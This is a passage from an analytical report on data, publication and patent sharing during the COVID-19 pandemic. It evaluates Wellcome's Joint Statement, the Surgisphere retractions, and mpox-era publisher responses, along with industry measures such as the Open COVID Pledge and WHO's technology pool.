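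*Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency* (Merson, Ndwandwe and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 18 registries worldwide whose records WHO combines, and found almost no difference between coronavirus studies and others in plans to share data. Of 6,108 coronavirus studies, 13.7% planned to share patient records, compared with 11.7% of studies on other diseases registered in 2020. Both figures are probably too low because several registries had passed little or no information on sharing to WHO, but the missing information affected the two groups to a similar extent. Across all diseases, studies with a commercial sponsor or funder were as likely to plan to share as those without one.

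Plans to share data often changed between registration and publication. Li and colleagues found 28 early publications from 26 coronavirus trials, and only seven had a data sharing statement. They could compare the paper with its ClinicalTrials.gov entry for 12 trials, and the two differed in eight. Four research teams had become willing to share, two had dropped their earlier promise, and two that had been undecided no longer mentioned the subject. With so few trials, this shows only that a registry entry is a poor guide to the eventual policy.

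The published statements only express intentions to share data, and neither study tested whether an outsider could obtain the records. Li and colleagues called the willingness to share "dismayingly low" and offered their own data tables on request.

### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020, two signatory journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Lancet*, published studies based on hospital records that Surgisphere, a small American company, claimed to have gathered from around the world. The *Lancet* study covered about 96,000 patients. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying against COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. Within days, WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial.

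Other researchers soon noticed implausible numbers and asked to see the records. Surgisphere refused to give them to independent auditors, citing its agreements with the hospitals. The company's founder was an author of both papers, but his co-authors lacked full access to the raw data and could not vouch for it. Both journals retracted the papers on 4 June.

Larrègue and colleagues point out that these papers came with supplementary tables, as a journal might expect from authors who were open about their material. But tables of results cannot show whether the patients exist, so someone has to see the original records to find out.

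Neither journal clearly broke the Joint Statement, since neither had promised to inspect data before publishing. But both had promised to help ensure that researchers shared data, and a journal's strongest means of doing so is to refuse papers whose data are not shared. A rule requiring researchers to deposit their data might not have stopped these two papers, because such rules normally exempt confidential patient records, and Surgisphere could have claimed the exemption. The journals would have needed an independent person to examine the records in confidence before publication. Auditors tried to examine them only after the papers had influenced treatment and research.

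### Why genome sequences were different

According to Chiarelli and colleagues, scientists put the virus's full genome sequence online within days of the virus being identified in China in January 2020, whereas this had taken almost three months for SARS in 2003. An academic told the evaluators that vaccine developers "didn't need the virus, we just needed the sequence". Scientists shared the sequence weeks before the Joint Statement, so this wasn't a result of the pledge.

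Genome sequences are easier to share than most medical data. They have a standard format and established archives, and most funders of genomic research require researchers to deposit them. A virus's genome also reveals much less about the patient than a medical record does.

GISAID, the most popular database for coronavirus sequences, also protected the interests of those who supplied them. It opened in 2008 for influenza viruses. Users must confirm their identity and agree to acknowledge the supplying laboratories, and they may not republish the data without permission. Many scientists welcomed these terms as fair to laboratories in poorer countries. Others objected that the terms prevent researchers from sharing datasets that combine GISAID's sequences with other material, which the older public databases allow. GISAID's success suggests that more people may contribute to an archive with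 some restrictions than to one with none, though the evaluators did not test this.

### Reasons for holding data back

Most of the evidence on why researchers withheld coronavirus data is indirect. Li and colleagues list practical obstacles to sharing data from clinical trials: the cost, the work of making records anonymous and handling requests, and the lack of academic credit. They think these obstacles matter more than any objection to sharing, partly because 24 of the 28 trial publications they found were free to read. That inference is reasonable but weak, because researchers lose little and gain readers when an article is free, whereas sharing a dataset may help a competitor.

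An emergency can make researchers worry more about competitors. Merson and colleagues suggest that the rush to publish on a new disease raises the academic value of any data about it, so those who hold the data have more to lose by releasing them. If that is right, a pledge that applies only in emergencies takes effect just when researchers are most tempted to withhold their data. A rule on crediting those who share data might help more than an appeal to their sense of duty.

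Collins and Alexander give fear of criticism as another reason researchers don't share. Publishing data and code makes it easier for others to find a researcher's mistakes, while a careless colleague who publishes neither is more likely to escape notice. The penalty for errors therefore falls mostly on people who follow good practice, which would not happen if everyone had to share.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to post data publicly, since details such as age, hospital and admission date can together identify a patient even without a name. It is a weaker reason not to share data at all, because access can be limited to approved researchers. The International COVID-19 Data Alliance, for example, gives accredited researchers access to health data inside a secure online workspace. Health Data Research UK convened the alliance in 2020 with money from Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and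 others. Such a system takes work to build and run, and the alliance's organisers began by identifying close to 100 good but isolated repositories of coronavirus data.

Researchers in poorer countries also worry that others will gain most from the data they supply, a concern familiar from the 2015 Geneva meeting. Chiarelli and colleagues found that rich countries were better able to use the information released during the pandemic because they had more money, equipment and staff. The promise to share data widely does not address how to divide the benefits.

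This concern did not make researchers in poorer countries less willing to share, at least in their stated plans. Merson and colleagues found that across all diseases in 2019 and 2020, 16.2% of studies recruiting only in low- and middle-income countries planned to share patient records, compared with 9.2% of those recruiting only in high-income countries. The rate was 50.3% for studies recruiting in sub-Saharan Africa. Funders' conditions and registries' rules may explain much of these differences. The reported rate for South Asia was only 2.7%, but India's registry had supplied no information on sharing plans. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that poorer countries were the main source of reluctance.

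### When journals required the data

Some journals require open data for publication. McGuinness and Sheppard tested whether this requirement works by comparing preprints with the versions later published in journals.

| Journal's policy | Papers | Open data in the preprint | Open data in the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required open data | 57 | 33.3% | 61.4% |
| Did not require it | 94 | 20.2% | 22.3% |

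In journals that required data sharing, 16 papers went from closed to open data and none went from open to closed. In other journals, ten became open and eight became closed. Authors who chose the stricter journals were already more likely to share data at the preprint stage, so a simple comparison of published articles would have exaggerated the rule's effect. Comparing each paper with its own preprint removes much of that bias, but not all, because some authors may have planned from the start to release their data on publication and picked a journal to match.

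McGuinness and Sheppard's comparison is also small. It covers only 151 articles, because just 379 of the preprints had reached a journal by then and more than half of those articles had no data availability statement. But a rise of 28 percentage points is much larger than a rise of two, and no other measure in the studies of coronavirus-era data was accompanied by a comparable improvement.

In the journals with stricter data-sharing requirements, 22 of the 57 papers still lacked open data. Most of these described data in repositories that control access, and some authors cited legal restrictions, which may be a legitimate reason. A few papers offered data only on request, apparently because nobody enforced the requirement.

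Few journals required data sharing when the pandemic began. McGuinness and Sheppard cite a survey of 318 biomedical journals in which about 20% did. The Joint Statement did not ask signatories to require it, and set no penalty for researchers who did not share their data. *Assessing the evolution of open science practices* (2022), a summary by Science-Metrix, which did the evaluation's statistical work, suggests that audits could have increased data sharing.

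Almost a year after the pledge, the publishers in the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative agreed to make data sharing mandatory. From 20 January 2021, the original members' journals would accept an article only if its authors had put the data in a public repository, according to Oxford e-Research Centre's *COVID-19 Rapid Review publishers agree to mandate data deposition*. Authors could no longer offer data on request, except for legal or ethical reasons, and had to declare any exception when they submitted the paper. Sarah Greaves, who coordinated the group, explained that "data available on request is often not truly available".

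Nobody seems to have measured what the rule achieved. About one in eight of the deposits that Sofi-Mahmudi and colleagues found came from *PLOS ONE*, more than from any other journal. *PLOS ONE* belongs to one of the founding publishers, but it also publishes an unusually large number of papers. Competing publishers did agree on a common requirement, which they had not managed for preprints. The centre's list of members does not include Elsevier or Sage, two of the five largest publishers.

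## What the statement changed, and for how long

Signatories made nearly all their coronavirus papers free to read, and they did better than other organisations on preprints and data. But these results don't show that the Joint Statement changed anything. Organisations joined voluntarily, mostly because the promises matched what they were already doing, so they would probably have done better than others even without the pledge. The pandemic also changed how researchers and journals with no link to the statement behaved. To credit the statement with an effect, an evaluator has to estimate what the signatories would have done if Wellcome had never published it.

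Chiarelli and colleagues tried to assess the statement's effects in their 2022 evaluation. They interviewed 16 people, surveyed the signatories and used a statistical analysis by Science-Metrix, a company that measures research output. The interviewees thought the statement had helped organisations to coordinate, but doubted that anyone could trace wider social or economic benefits to it. The statistical analysis is a more direct test of the statement's effects than the interviews.

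### Comparing changes instead of levels

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, who ran the analysis, used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. One group consisted of papers linked to a signatory, the other of papers with no such link. There were no COVID-19 papers before the pandemic, so the analysts used papers from 2018 and 2019 on influenza, SARS, MERS and other respiratory viruses as their starting point. They compared these with coronavirus papers from January 2020 to October 2021. (Chiarelli and colleagues describe the comparison papers in one passage as coming "from the same period" as the coronavirus papers, but the technical report gives the earlier dates.)

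Subtracting each group's earlier level removes any lasting advantage signatories had, and subtracting the non-signatories' change removes the pandemic's effect on both groups. The remainder estimates the effect of the statement, provided that the two groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points without it.

The evaluation contains the figures for two worked examples. "Accessible" here means either open access or free to read.

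| | Respiratory-virus papers, 2018–2019 | Coronavirus papers, 2020–2021 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a preprint, signatories | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Had a preprint, others | 1% | 5% | +4 |
| Accessible, signatories | 94% | 99% | +5 |
| Accessible, others | 84% | 100% | +16 |

The share of signatories' papers with a preprint rose nine points, from 2% to 11%, while the share for non-signatories rose four. This five-point difference suggests that the statement led to a preprint for about one in twenty of the signatories' coronavirus papers.

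That conclusion depends on measuring change in percentage points. In relative terms, both groups' rates rose about fivefold. If the pandemic had multiplied everyone's rate by five and the statement had done nothing, signatories would have gone from 2% to 10% and the others from 1% to 5%, and this measure would still have shown a four-point gain from the statement. Nobody knows whether an emergency adds the same number of points to every group's rate or multiplies each rate by the same factor, so the five-point gain is weaker evidence than it first appears.

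Comparing gains in access can't show whether the statement worked, because 94% of signatories' papers were already accessible and that share could rise by at most six points. It rose five, while the share for non-signatories rose 16, to 100%. The difference is minus 11 points, which taken literally means that the statement made papers harder to access. Even if signatories had made every paper accessible, the result would have been minus ten.

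The two examples also come from different sets of papers. The preprint figures match the version of the analysis that included every paper the analysts could classify. Chiarelli and colleagues do not say which version the access figures come from, but they match only one, which was restricted to a much smaller set of authors. With all classified papers and a looser definition of a signatory paper, the gain in access was 9.5 points.

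### Six versions of the same test

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues ran six versions of their analysis, applying two definitions of a signatory paper in three ways. The looser definition required a signatory funder or a signatory journal, and the stricter one required both. They applied each definition to all classified papers, then only to papers by authors who had published in all four groups, and finally to those same papers weighted so that every group had the same mix of authors.

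Comparing papers by the same authors is a useful check because it removes many differences in field, seniority and country. But it also leaves far fewer papers, written by people with unusually varied publication records.

The analysts tested how stable each estimate was by repeatedly redrewing their samples at random and recording the range that contained 95% of the results. The last column below counts the versions in which that range excluded zero, meaning the direction of the effect was reasonably secure. The analysts had too few papers to calculate some of the data results.

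| Share of journal papers that | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Versions with a range that excluded zero |
|---|---|---|
| Had an earlier preprint | +4.6 to +28.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Were free to read on the publisher's site without an open licence | +7.2 to +18.2 | 3 of 6 |
| Appeared in fully open access journals | −14.8 to −0.4 | 1 of 6 |
| Were accessible in any way | −11.8 to +9.5 | 2 of 6, in opposite directions |
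| Had a data availability statement | −21.4 to +6.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Named a data repository | −2.2 to +12.2 | 0 of 4 |

Preprints are the only outcome on which all six versions agree, and Vignola-Gagné and colleagues conclude that the statement probably contributed to the increase. How much it contributed is very uncertain. The highest estimate comes from papers with both a signatory funder and a signatory journal, by authors who had published in all four groups. In that set, the preprint rate rose from 5% to 45% for signatories and from about zero to 12% for the others.

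Such a large rise may mean that the pledge worked best when a funder and a journal both encouraged preprints. But some of these funders had favoured preprints before 2020. In its 2018 statement on Ebola, Wellcome encouraged its researchers to share findings as preprints or on open publishing platforms. The medical preprint server medRxiv also opened in mid-2019, and researchers whose funders favoured preprints were probably quicker to use it. Preprints could therefore have increased more among signatories even without the Joint Statement.

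The gain in free-to-read articles is harder to explain by the pandemic alone. The free-to-read share of signatories' papers rose from 17% to 35%, while the share among other papers hardly changed, although their publishers faced the same emergency. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues call this result statistically robust in four versions, but only three of their published ranges exclude zero. The finding fits what the five largest publishers said they were doing. It doesn't establish why they did it, since two of them had coronavirus pages before the statement appeared, and many publishers also joined the March 2020 agreement.

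In the same analysis, the share of signatories' papers in fully open access journals stayed level while the share among non-signatories rose. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues suggest that the statement may have encouraged temporary free access at the expense of permanent open access. This is plausible, because an author whose article will be free anyway has less reason to choose an open access journal. But open access publishers outside the pledge may instead have attracted a growing share of coronavirus papers for other reasons, and only one of the six ranges excludes zero.

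The analysis found no detectable effect on data sharing. Some estimates are positive and others negative, with very wide ranges, so the evaluators cannot say whether the statement did not increase sharing or increased it by too little for them to detect.

Signatories' coronavirus papers also gained more citations in policy documents. In the version of the analysis with all classified papers and the looser definition, signatories' score on a citation index rose from 3.6 to 13.0, while the others' rose from 3.5 to 6.6. A score of 1 is the average for a paper's field and year. Signatories gained more in all six versions, but the difference was secure in only two. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues did not test whether the papers officials cited were the ones with preprints or shared data. Officials in a hurry may simply have turned to the best-known journals, most of which had signed.

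### Papers and causes the analysis could not separate

The analysts could classify only 37% of the coronavirus journal papers and 13% of the preprints, mainly because funding information was missing. Too few preprint observations remained for a reliable difference-in-differences analysis, so all the estimates above are for journal papers.

About 93,000 journal papers had no usable funding data, roughly ten times the number in the non-signatory group, and classifying them could change the results. Of these unclassified papers, 34% were free to read without an open licence, close to the 35% in signatory journals and far above the 14% among papers classified as non-signatory. If many of the unclassified papers came from publishers that never signed, those publishers were also removing paywalls, and the estimated effect of the statement is too high.

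The comparison papers are a further weakness, because research on respiratory viruses before 2020 was mainly biomedical, while research on COVID-19 also included economics, education and computer science. Restricting the analysis to the same authors reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an author may write a different kind of paper in a pandemic.

Even with complete records, the method could not separate the statement's effects from those of anything else signatories did in response to the pandemic. If a funder would have told its researchers to post preprints anyway, the analysis still counts the resulting preprints as effects of the statement. Chiarelli and colleagues also could not control for other appeals that reached the same organisations, such as an open letter on COVID-19 data in April 2020 and a UNESCO appeal for open science that October.

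The method could also underestimate the pledge's effect. A journal that had not signed may have opened its papers because its large competitors had, or an author may have posted a preprint after hearing about the statement from a colleague. The method counts such changes as part of the general effect of the pandemic and subtracts them, so it would miss much of the benefit if the pledge had influenced the whole research community.

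Chiarelli and colleagues therefore describe the statement's effect as "likely". They suspect that without it, signatories would have responded less consistently, each focusing on the kind of openness it preferred. Wellcome is more cautious in its summary of the evaluation, *Investigating the effects of open sharing commitments*, and acknowledges that it was difficult to tell whether the statement or other developments had caused the changes.

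The evaluation's funders and analysts both had an interest in the result. Three signatories, including Wellcome, paid for the evaluation, and Science-Metrix belongs to Elsevier, another signatory. The published record of the technical report, *Annex A* by Vignola-Gagné, Campbell and colleagues (2022), lists 21 contributors, 17 of whom worked for Elsevier or its subsidiaries. One of those subsidiaries runs SSRN, a preprint server that had signed the statement and supplied data for the study. One of the two clearest positive findings is due to free-to-read articles from five publishers, including Elsevier.

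The evaluators took some precautions. An advisory group included Alice Norton, Ludo Waltman and WHO's Robert Terry, who had all worked on the shortcomings of research sharing. The analysts released most of their data and code, so an independent team could repeat much of the analysis, although the files omit text extracts from articles that were not open access. The analysts also published results that were awkward for signatories, including the relative loss in open access journals.

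### How long the Zika statement's effect lasted

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues studied the Joint Statement's 2016 predecessor by following papers on Zika from 2016 to 2020 and comparing them with papers on dengue, yellow fever and other viral diseases spread mostly by insects. Signatories of the 2016 statement differed noticeably from other organisations in how often they posted preprints and named data repositories. In 2017, about 5% of their Zika papers had an earlier preprint, compared with less than 1% of other organisations' Zika papers. About 6% named a data repository, while almost none of the others did.

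The analysts think the statement probably contributed to both differences in 2016 and 2017 but had little distinct effect after 2018. The share of signatories' Zika papers with a preprint kept rising, to 10% in 2020, but the share for their papers on the comparison diseases caught up, rising from 2% in 2018 to 9% in 2020. The Zika statement may have introduced some signatories to preprints, which they later used more widely, or they may have adopted preprints along with the rest of biology.

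In 2016, 24% of the signatory-linked Zika papers were free to read without an open licence. That share had halved by 2018 and was 10% in 2019 and 2020. Publishers were evidently removing fewer paywalls once Zika was no longer urgent. Readers could still access between 80% and 90% of the papers throughout, because more authors were using open access journals.

This test is weaker than the one for COVID-19 because too few Zika papers were published before 2016 to provide a baseline. The analysts could compare trends but could not calculate a difference-in-differences. Johansson and colleagues had found that publishers that signed were already attracting more preprints before February 2016, so some of the early gap in preprints probably predated the statement.

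Chiarelli and colleagues also doubt that the Zika statement is a good guide to how long the COVID-19 pledge would matter, since the pledge covered much more of the relevant research and coincided with larger changes. They expected signatories to keep the procedures they had built, such as labels for identifying relevant papers, and to reuse them in another crisis. Signatories soon had the chance to do so in a new outbreak.

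### Mpox in 2022 and 2024

The signatories of the Joint Statement had said they intended to apply its principles to similar outbreaks in future. In July 2022, WHO declared an international emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox. On 4 August, science advisers from 21 countries and the European Commission's advisory group asked publishers in a letter to "voluntarily agree" to put papers on the virus and its relatives into public repositories, on terms that allowed reuse, for at least the duration of the crisis (Government of Canada, *Immediate Access to Scholarly Materials Related to Monkeypox*, 2022).

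The advisers mentioned the COVID-19, Ebola and Zika outbreaks but not the Joint Statement. They made a new request to organisations that had already said they intended to do much of what the letter proposed.

Publishers responded quickly. Springer Nature opened its mpox content on the day of the letter, citing WHO's declaration (*In response to the global Mpox outbreak*, 2022). Elsevier opened its health and biomedical articles. By 15 August, the *Lancet*, *Science*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and several other journals had joined them, according to *The Scholarly Publishing Community and Research Organizations Respond to the Monkeypox Public Health Emergency* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2022). Taylor & Francis followed; *Taylor and Francis joins other major publishers in making monkeypox content free to access* (Research Professional News) describes this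 as a response to the advisers' appeal.

These signatories did what they had promised, at least on free access. It is much less certain that the promise influenced them, because WHO's declaration and the advisers' letter are enough to explain their actions. Their experience in 2020 may have mattered more, since these publishers already knew how to find the papers on one disease and remove their paywalls.

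The timing also suggests that the promise did not take effect automatically. In June, a WHO committee advised against declaring the outbreak an emergency. Wellcome (2022), responding to that decision and to the outbreak's spread, was already urging faster action and more research. The Joint Statement did not require signatories to wait for a declaration, but Springer Nature announced free access only after there was one.

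The other promises received less attention. The advisers asked publishers to encourage authors to deposit their data, and the White House office recommended preprint servers to researchers. Neither asked publishers or funders to ensure that papers appeared as preprints, or to send manuscripts to WHO. The shared archive did have better licensing terms than in 2020. According to the National Library of Medicine's *PMC Mpox Collection*, articles needed a machine-readable licence, preferably from Creative Commons. But the Library accepted articles only from publishers that already supplied PubMed Central, a rule it had relaxed for COVID-19.

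cOAlition S, a group of research funders that promotes open access, was unimpressed by the need to ask again. In cOAlition S's *Monkeypox and open access* (2022), its director, Johan Rooryck, counted four disease-specific appeals in less than seven years and wrote that this "looks like carelessness". Rooryck proposed that funders require immediate open access, with a licence for reuse, for all the research they support. Nobody would then have to decide which diseases were urgent enough.

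For new research, a permanent rule of this kind would work better than repeated appeals, because it is always in force and the publisher cannot later restore a paywall. Rooryck acknowledged that it would not open older papers. That is a serious gap when an outbreak involves a known virus. Scientists had studied mpox for decades, so doctors in 2022 needed the existing literature as well as new findings. Only the publishers could open most of the older articles still behind paywalls.

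WHO declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, after a severe outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo spread to neighbouring countries. In its response that day, Wellcome called for better surveillance and a coordinated international effort, and said a lack of knowledge was hampering disease control. It did not ask journals or funders to share findings, or mention the 2020 pledge it had organised. The following month, Wang and Gao (2024) examined how promptly African mpox genomes were reaching public databases, to identify where data sharing needed to improve.

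It is less clear whether the pledge applied to avian influenza. H5N1 spread among dairy cattle in the United States in 2024, but WHO did not declare an international emergency over it that year. The signatories could still have applied their principles, but no one was responsible for deciding that they should.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. It will bind the countries that ratify it, but it doesn't directly bind journals, foundations or individual researchers, so it doesn't replace the Joint Statement's promises on articles and preprints.

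The WHO Pandemic Agreement's closest counterpart to the promise to share data is a planned system for sharing pathogens. Countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. This exchange addresses poorer countries' worry about who benefits from their data, which the Joint Statement did not address.

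The member states adopted the treaty before negotiating the annex that would contain its detailed rules. Countries cannot sign the treaty until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, has adopted that annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The 2020 pledge was much weaker but much faster to arrange, and Wellcome was able to publish it the day after the emergency began.

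### Six recommendations for the next pledge

Chiarelli and colleagues thought that statements like Wellcome's were worth repeating, with changes. They made six recommendations to whoever writes the next one:

1. Set firmer expectations for preprints and data. Journals and funders could, for example, ask for the permanent identifier of each dataset.
2. Decide at the start how to measure success, and tell signatories which figures to collect.
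3. Explain what each promise means for a publisher, a funder or a university, with practical guidance on carrying it out.
4. Give signatories a way to learn from one another, so that a journal with a basic submission system can copy what a better-equipped one has done.
5. Consider the long-term effects of each promise, including whether temporary free access will displace permanent open access.
6. Assess the effects on low- and middle-income countries, and include specific commitments to credit researchers there when others reuse their work.

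The second recommendation would do most to show whether the statement caused any change. If signatories had recorded their preprint and data-sharing rates before and after they joined, the analysts would not have had to discard most of the papers, though they would still have needed comparable records from organisations that did not sign. None of the six recommendations covers who should put the promises into effect when a new outbreak begins, a task that fell to governments' science advisers in 2022.

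## What competing companies agreed to share during the pandemic

The journals that signed the Joint Statement gave away access to other people's findings. Companies faced a harder request during the pandemic, which was to share their own patents, manufacturing methods and plans with rivals. A company that agrees may lose sales to the firm it helps, so the companies' response is a more direct test of what competitors will share in an emergency.

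### The Open COVID Pledge

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19*, Contreras describes several disputes that made people fear patents would slow the response to the virus. In March 2020, for example, Labrador Diagnostics sued the makers of a coronavirus test over patents that had belonged to Theranos, a defunct blood-testing company. After bad publicity, Labrador's parent company dropped the lawsuit and offered free licences to anyone testing for COVID-19.

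Contreras was one of the volunteers who launched the Open COVID Pledge on 7 April 2020, so that other companies could make a similar offer without drafting their own terms. According to the Open COVID Pledge's *Make the pledge to share*, a company first announced that its intellectual property was free to use against the pandemic, then issued a licence setting out the details. The organisers supplied a standard licence that let anyone use the company's patents and copyrights to diagnose, prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 without paying or negotiating. They wanted commitments that a court could enforce, even against someone who later bought the patents, whereas the Joint Statement's promises were much looser.

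To attract large companies, the organisers limited the licence to work on COVID-19 and set it to end no later than 1 January 2023. WHO did not end the emergency until May 2023, so the standard licence expired first unless a company extended it. The law firm Pillsbury advised users to consider what would happen to unsold products when their licence expired.

Intel was the first large company to join. Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft followed within two weeks, and by mid-June more than 30 organisations had pledged an estimated 500,000 patents. Contreras rates the amount pledged as high for digital technology, medium for protective equipment and low for diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments. Some patents were clearly relevant, such as Microsoft's on using machine learning to design vaccines, while others were less so, such as Uber's on letting drivers choose routes according to safety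 conditions. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much useful technology became available.

Nobody knows how much of what the companies shared was used, because users did not have to identify themselves. Contreras, a founder of the pledge with an interest in its success, thinks it may have encouraged companies to develop products by reducing the fear of lawsuits, but he accepts that its effect is hard to measure.

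Hardly any drug companies joined the pledge. Contreras suggests that they expected large profits from COVID-19 products and depend on patents much more than electronics companies do. They also had legitimate concerns about the quality and safety of medicines that other firms might make under an open licence. Software companies gave up little by joining, since their patents stayed in force for everything except COVID-19.

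### Promises by individual drug companies

Some drug companies made their own offers, often under pressure. Doctors were trying AbbVie's HIV drug Kaletra against the coronavirus, and AbbVie stopped enforcing its patents on the drug two days after Israel permitted imports of generic copies. In May 2020, while campaigners were urging governments to override its patents on the antiviral remdesivir, Gilead licensed five manufacturers in Egypt, India and Pakistan to sell the drug in 127 countries, mostly poorer ones, and kept the richer markets for itself. It also promised to share its production technology with them. The manufacturers owed no royalties until WHO ended the emergency or regulators approved another treatment or a vaccine.

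Moderna made a broader promise in October 2020, saying it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic. In March 2022 it "updated" the pledge, making it permanent for producers in low-income countries. That August, while WHO's emergency declaration was still in force, it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, its main rivals in mRNA vaccines, and argued that the original pledge no longer bound it. Contreras doubts that Moderna could legally withdraw its promise, but the company had left room for dispute by not specifying a date or test for the end of the pandemic.

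### WHO's technology pool

WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) on 29 May 2020. WHO's *Solidarity Call to Action* asked companies and research institutes to grant non-exclusive, worldwide licences to manufacture their COVID-19 products. Owners could instead agree not to enforce their rights during the pandemic. The UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool would negotiate each licence and issue sublicences to qualified manufacturers. C-TAP allowed owners to charge royalties, and it also covered the manufacturing know-how and data that factories need in addition to legal permission.

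Eight months later, C-TAP had received nothing, according to a *Guardian* report carried in KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Sharing Zero Covid Information With Pool Set Up By WHO*. In May 2021, WHO's director-general said he was "holding the door open" for drug companies (UN News, 2021). The first contribution came that November, from a public research body. Announcements by the Medicines Patent Pool (2022) and reporting by Health Policy Watch cover later contributions.

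| Date | Contributor | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Spanish National Research Council | An antibody test |
| May 2022 | US National Institutes of Health | 11 technologies, including the stabilised spike protein used in existing vaccines |
| August 2023 | Medigen, a Taiwanese company | A vaccine |
| August 2023 | Spanish National Research Council | A vaccine prototype |
| August 2023 | University of Chile | Technology for an antibody test |

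Medigen was the first private company to contribute, three months after the emergency ended. Its chief executive said he wanted to set a precedent for future health crises.

*Make pooling work to end pandemics* (Hochberger, 2022) found that by late 2022 only one manufacturer, Biotech Africa in South Africa, had taken a sublicence from the pool, for the Spanish test.

### Why drug companies declined

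The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers & Associations, which represents the large companies, issued a statement of their objections the day before the pool opened. IFPMA (2020) denied that patents were holding back research or access, and called worldwide, non-exclusive licences a "one-size-fits all" approach. It preferred agreements tailored to each product and country, which companies had already made through the Medicines Patent Pool for HIV drugs.

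Company leaders were blunter at a press briefing the same day. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous", saying companies were investing billions and might have their discoveries taken. AstraZeneca's Pascal Soriot had not heard of the pool, but said that "if you don't protect IP, there's no incentive for anybody to innovate". LSIPR's *Big pharma pushes back against WHO patent pool* notes that the pool was voluntary and could not take companies' discoveries.

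The federation's director, Thomas Cueni, argued more convincingly that know-how was a bigger obstacle to making vaccines than patents. Knowledge Ecology International's *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19 Pool* replies that the pool asked for know-how too. Both points are right, but WHO was asking for a lot. To pass on know-how, a company has to send its own specialists to train another manufacturer, which may still be competing with it years later. An official at the Gates Foundation also told Hochberger that no mRNA factories were idle merely for lack of permission.

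Critics thought companies should not have had the choice. Winnie Byanyima, the head of the United Nations AIDS programme, objected that private companies were deciding how many vaccines the world got and at what price, Health Policy Watch reported. Medicines Law & Policy, a group of legal experts, pointed out that governments were paying for much of the research. It wanted them to require companies that took public money to license the results to C-TAP. In a study that campaigners for wider sharing commissioned and paid for, Hochberger wrote that governments missed that opportunity when they negotiated their vaccine contracts.

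WHO also ran the pool with few staff and little money. Hochberger found three WHO staff working on it, all part-time, with about ten outside consultants. Although 43 countries had endorsed the call, only Spain and Belgium contributed money, a total of €3 million over five years. Staff were slow to answer offers and wary of products that regulators had not yet approved. Talks with the Texas developers of the vaccine Corbevax and talks about a Cuban vaccine produced no agreement. Some developers found other partners after their products were approved.

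Better management by WHO might therefore have brought several smaller vaccine developers into the pool, but it probably would not have won over Pfizer or AstraZeneca, whose leaders had objected to the principle before WHO began running the pool.

### The antibody makers' exchange

Two months after that briefing, AstraZeneca and five rivals received US government clearance to share information about their factories. They needed clearance because competitors that know one another's production capacity can agree to make less and charge more, which antitrust law forbids.

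The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, promised on 24 March 2020 to answer companies' questions about joint COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Such reviews usually take several months, according to the American Health Law Association. The Justice Department's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* lists six resulting letters, on subjects from protective equipment to the culling of pigs that farmers could not sell. White & Case's *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations* reports that the first two letters took five and six days, and that the companies had already begun working together.

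The six antibody companies were Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK. Each was working on monoclonal antibodies, which are manufactured copies of proteins that the immune system uses against a virus. Living cells produce them in steel tanks that hold up to 20,000 litres. Few factories can do this on a large scale, and adapting one to a new antibody can take months.

Each company therefore had to reserve factory space before it knew whether its drug worked. If one company's antibody failed and another's succeeded, the first company could use its reserved space to make the successful drug, but only if the two had planned for this early enough. Barnett (2020) made this case for the companies on 15 July in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*. Likely demand was far more than any one company could meet. Duke University estimated that the United States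 alone would need at least 25 million doses, nearly half the number of antibody doses sold there for all diseases in 2019.

Delrahim (2020), who headed the department's Antitrust Division, replied on 23 July that he did not intend to challenge the plan. In his letter, he specified what the companies proposed to exchange.

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Factory capacity that each company had independently decided to offer for COVID-19 antibodies, and when it would be free | Capacity and output for other drugs |
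| Technical details of factories and production processes | Research, sales and marketing plans |
| Sources and amounts of raw materials | Prices, production costs and commercial terms |

The clearance lasted a year, and the companies could ask for an extension. It did not require them to share information; Barnett had written only that they "may wish to exchange" it, and each company would still decide for itself whether to build more capacity. Pharmaceutical Technology noted that Regeneron, which was developing a prominent antibody treatment, was not part of the group.

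Delrahim mentions that some of the proposed activity was already under way, so the companies had probably exchanged some information by July. Neither they nor the department appears to have published how much they exchanged or whether it led to additional doses.

### Cost, recipients and legal cover

The commercial cost of sharing best explains which companies took part. Technology companies pledged patents that earned them little from COVID-19, and public research bodies supplied nearly everything in C-TAP. The companies with valuable vaccines stayed out. A general attitude to openness does not explain the pattern, since AstraZeneca's chief executive defended patents in May, yet the company joined the antibody exchange in July. AbCellera was even more selective. According to Contreras, it sued a rival that July over patents on equipment for discovering antibodies, including those against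 the coronavirus.

The antibody makers also had something to gain from offering help, since any of them might end up with the successful drug and need the others' factories. A company that contributed to C-TAP could expect royalties at most.

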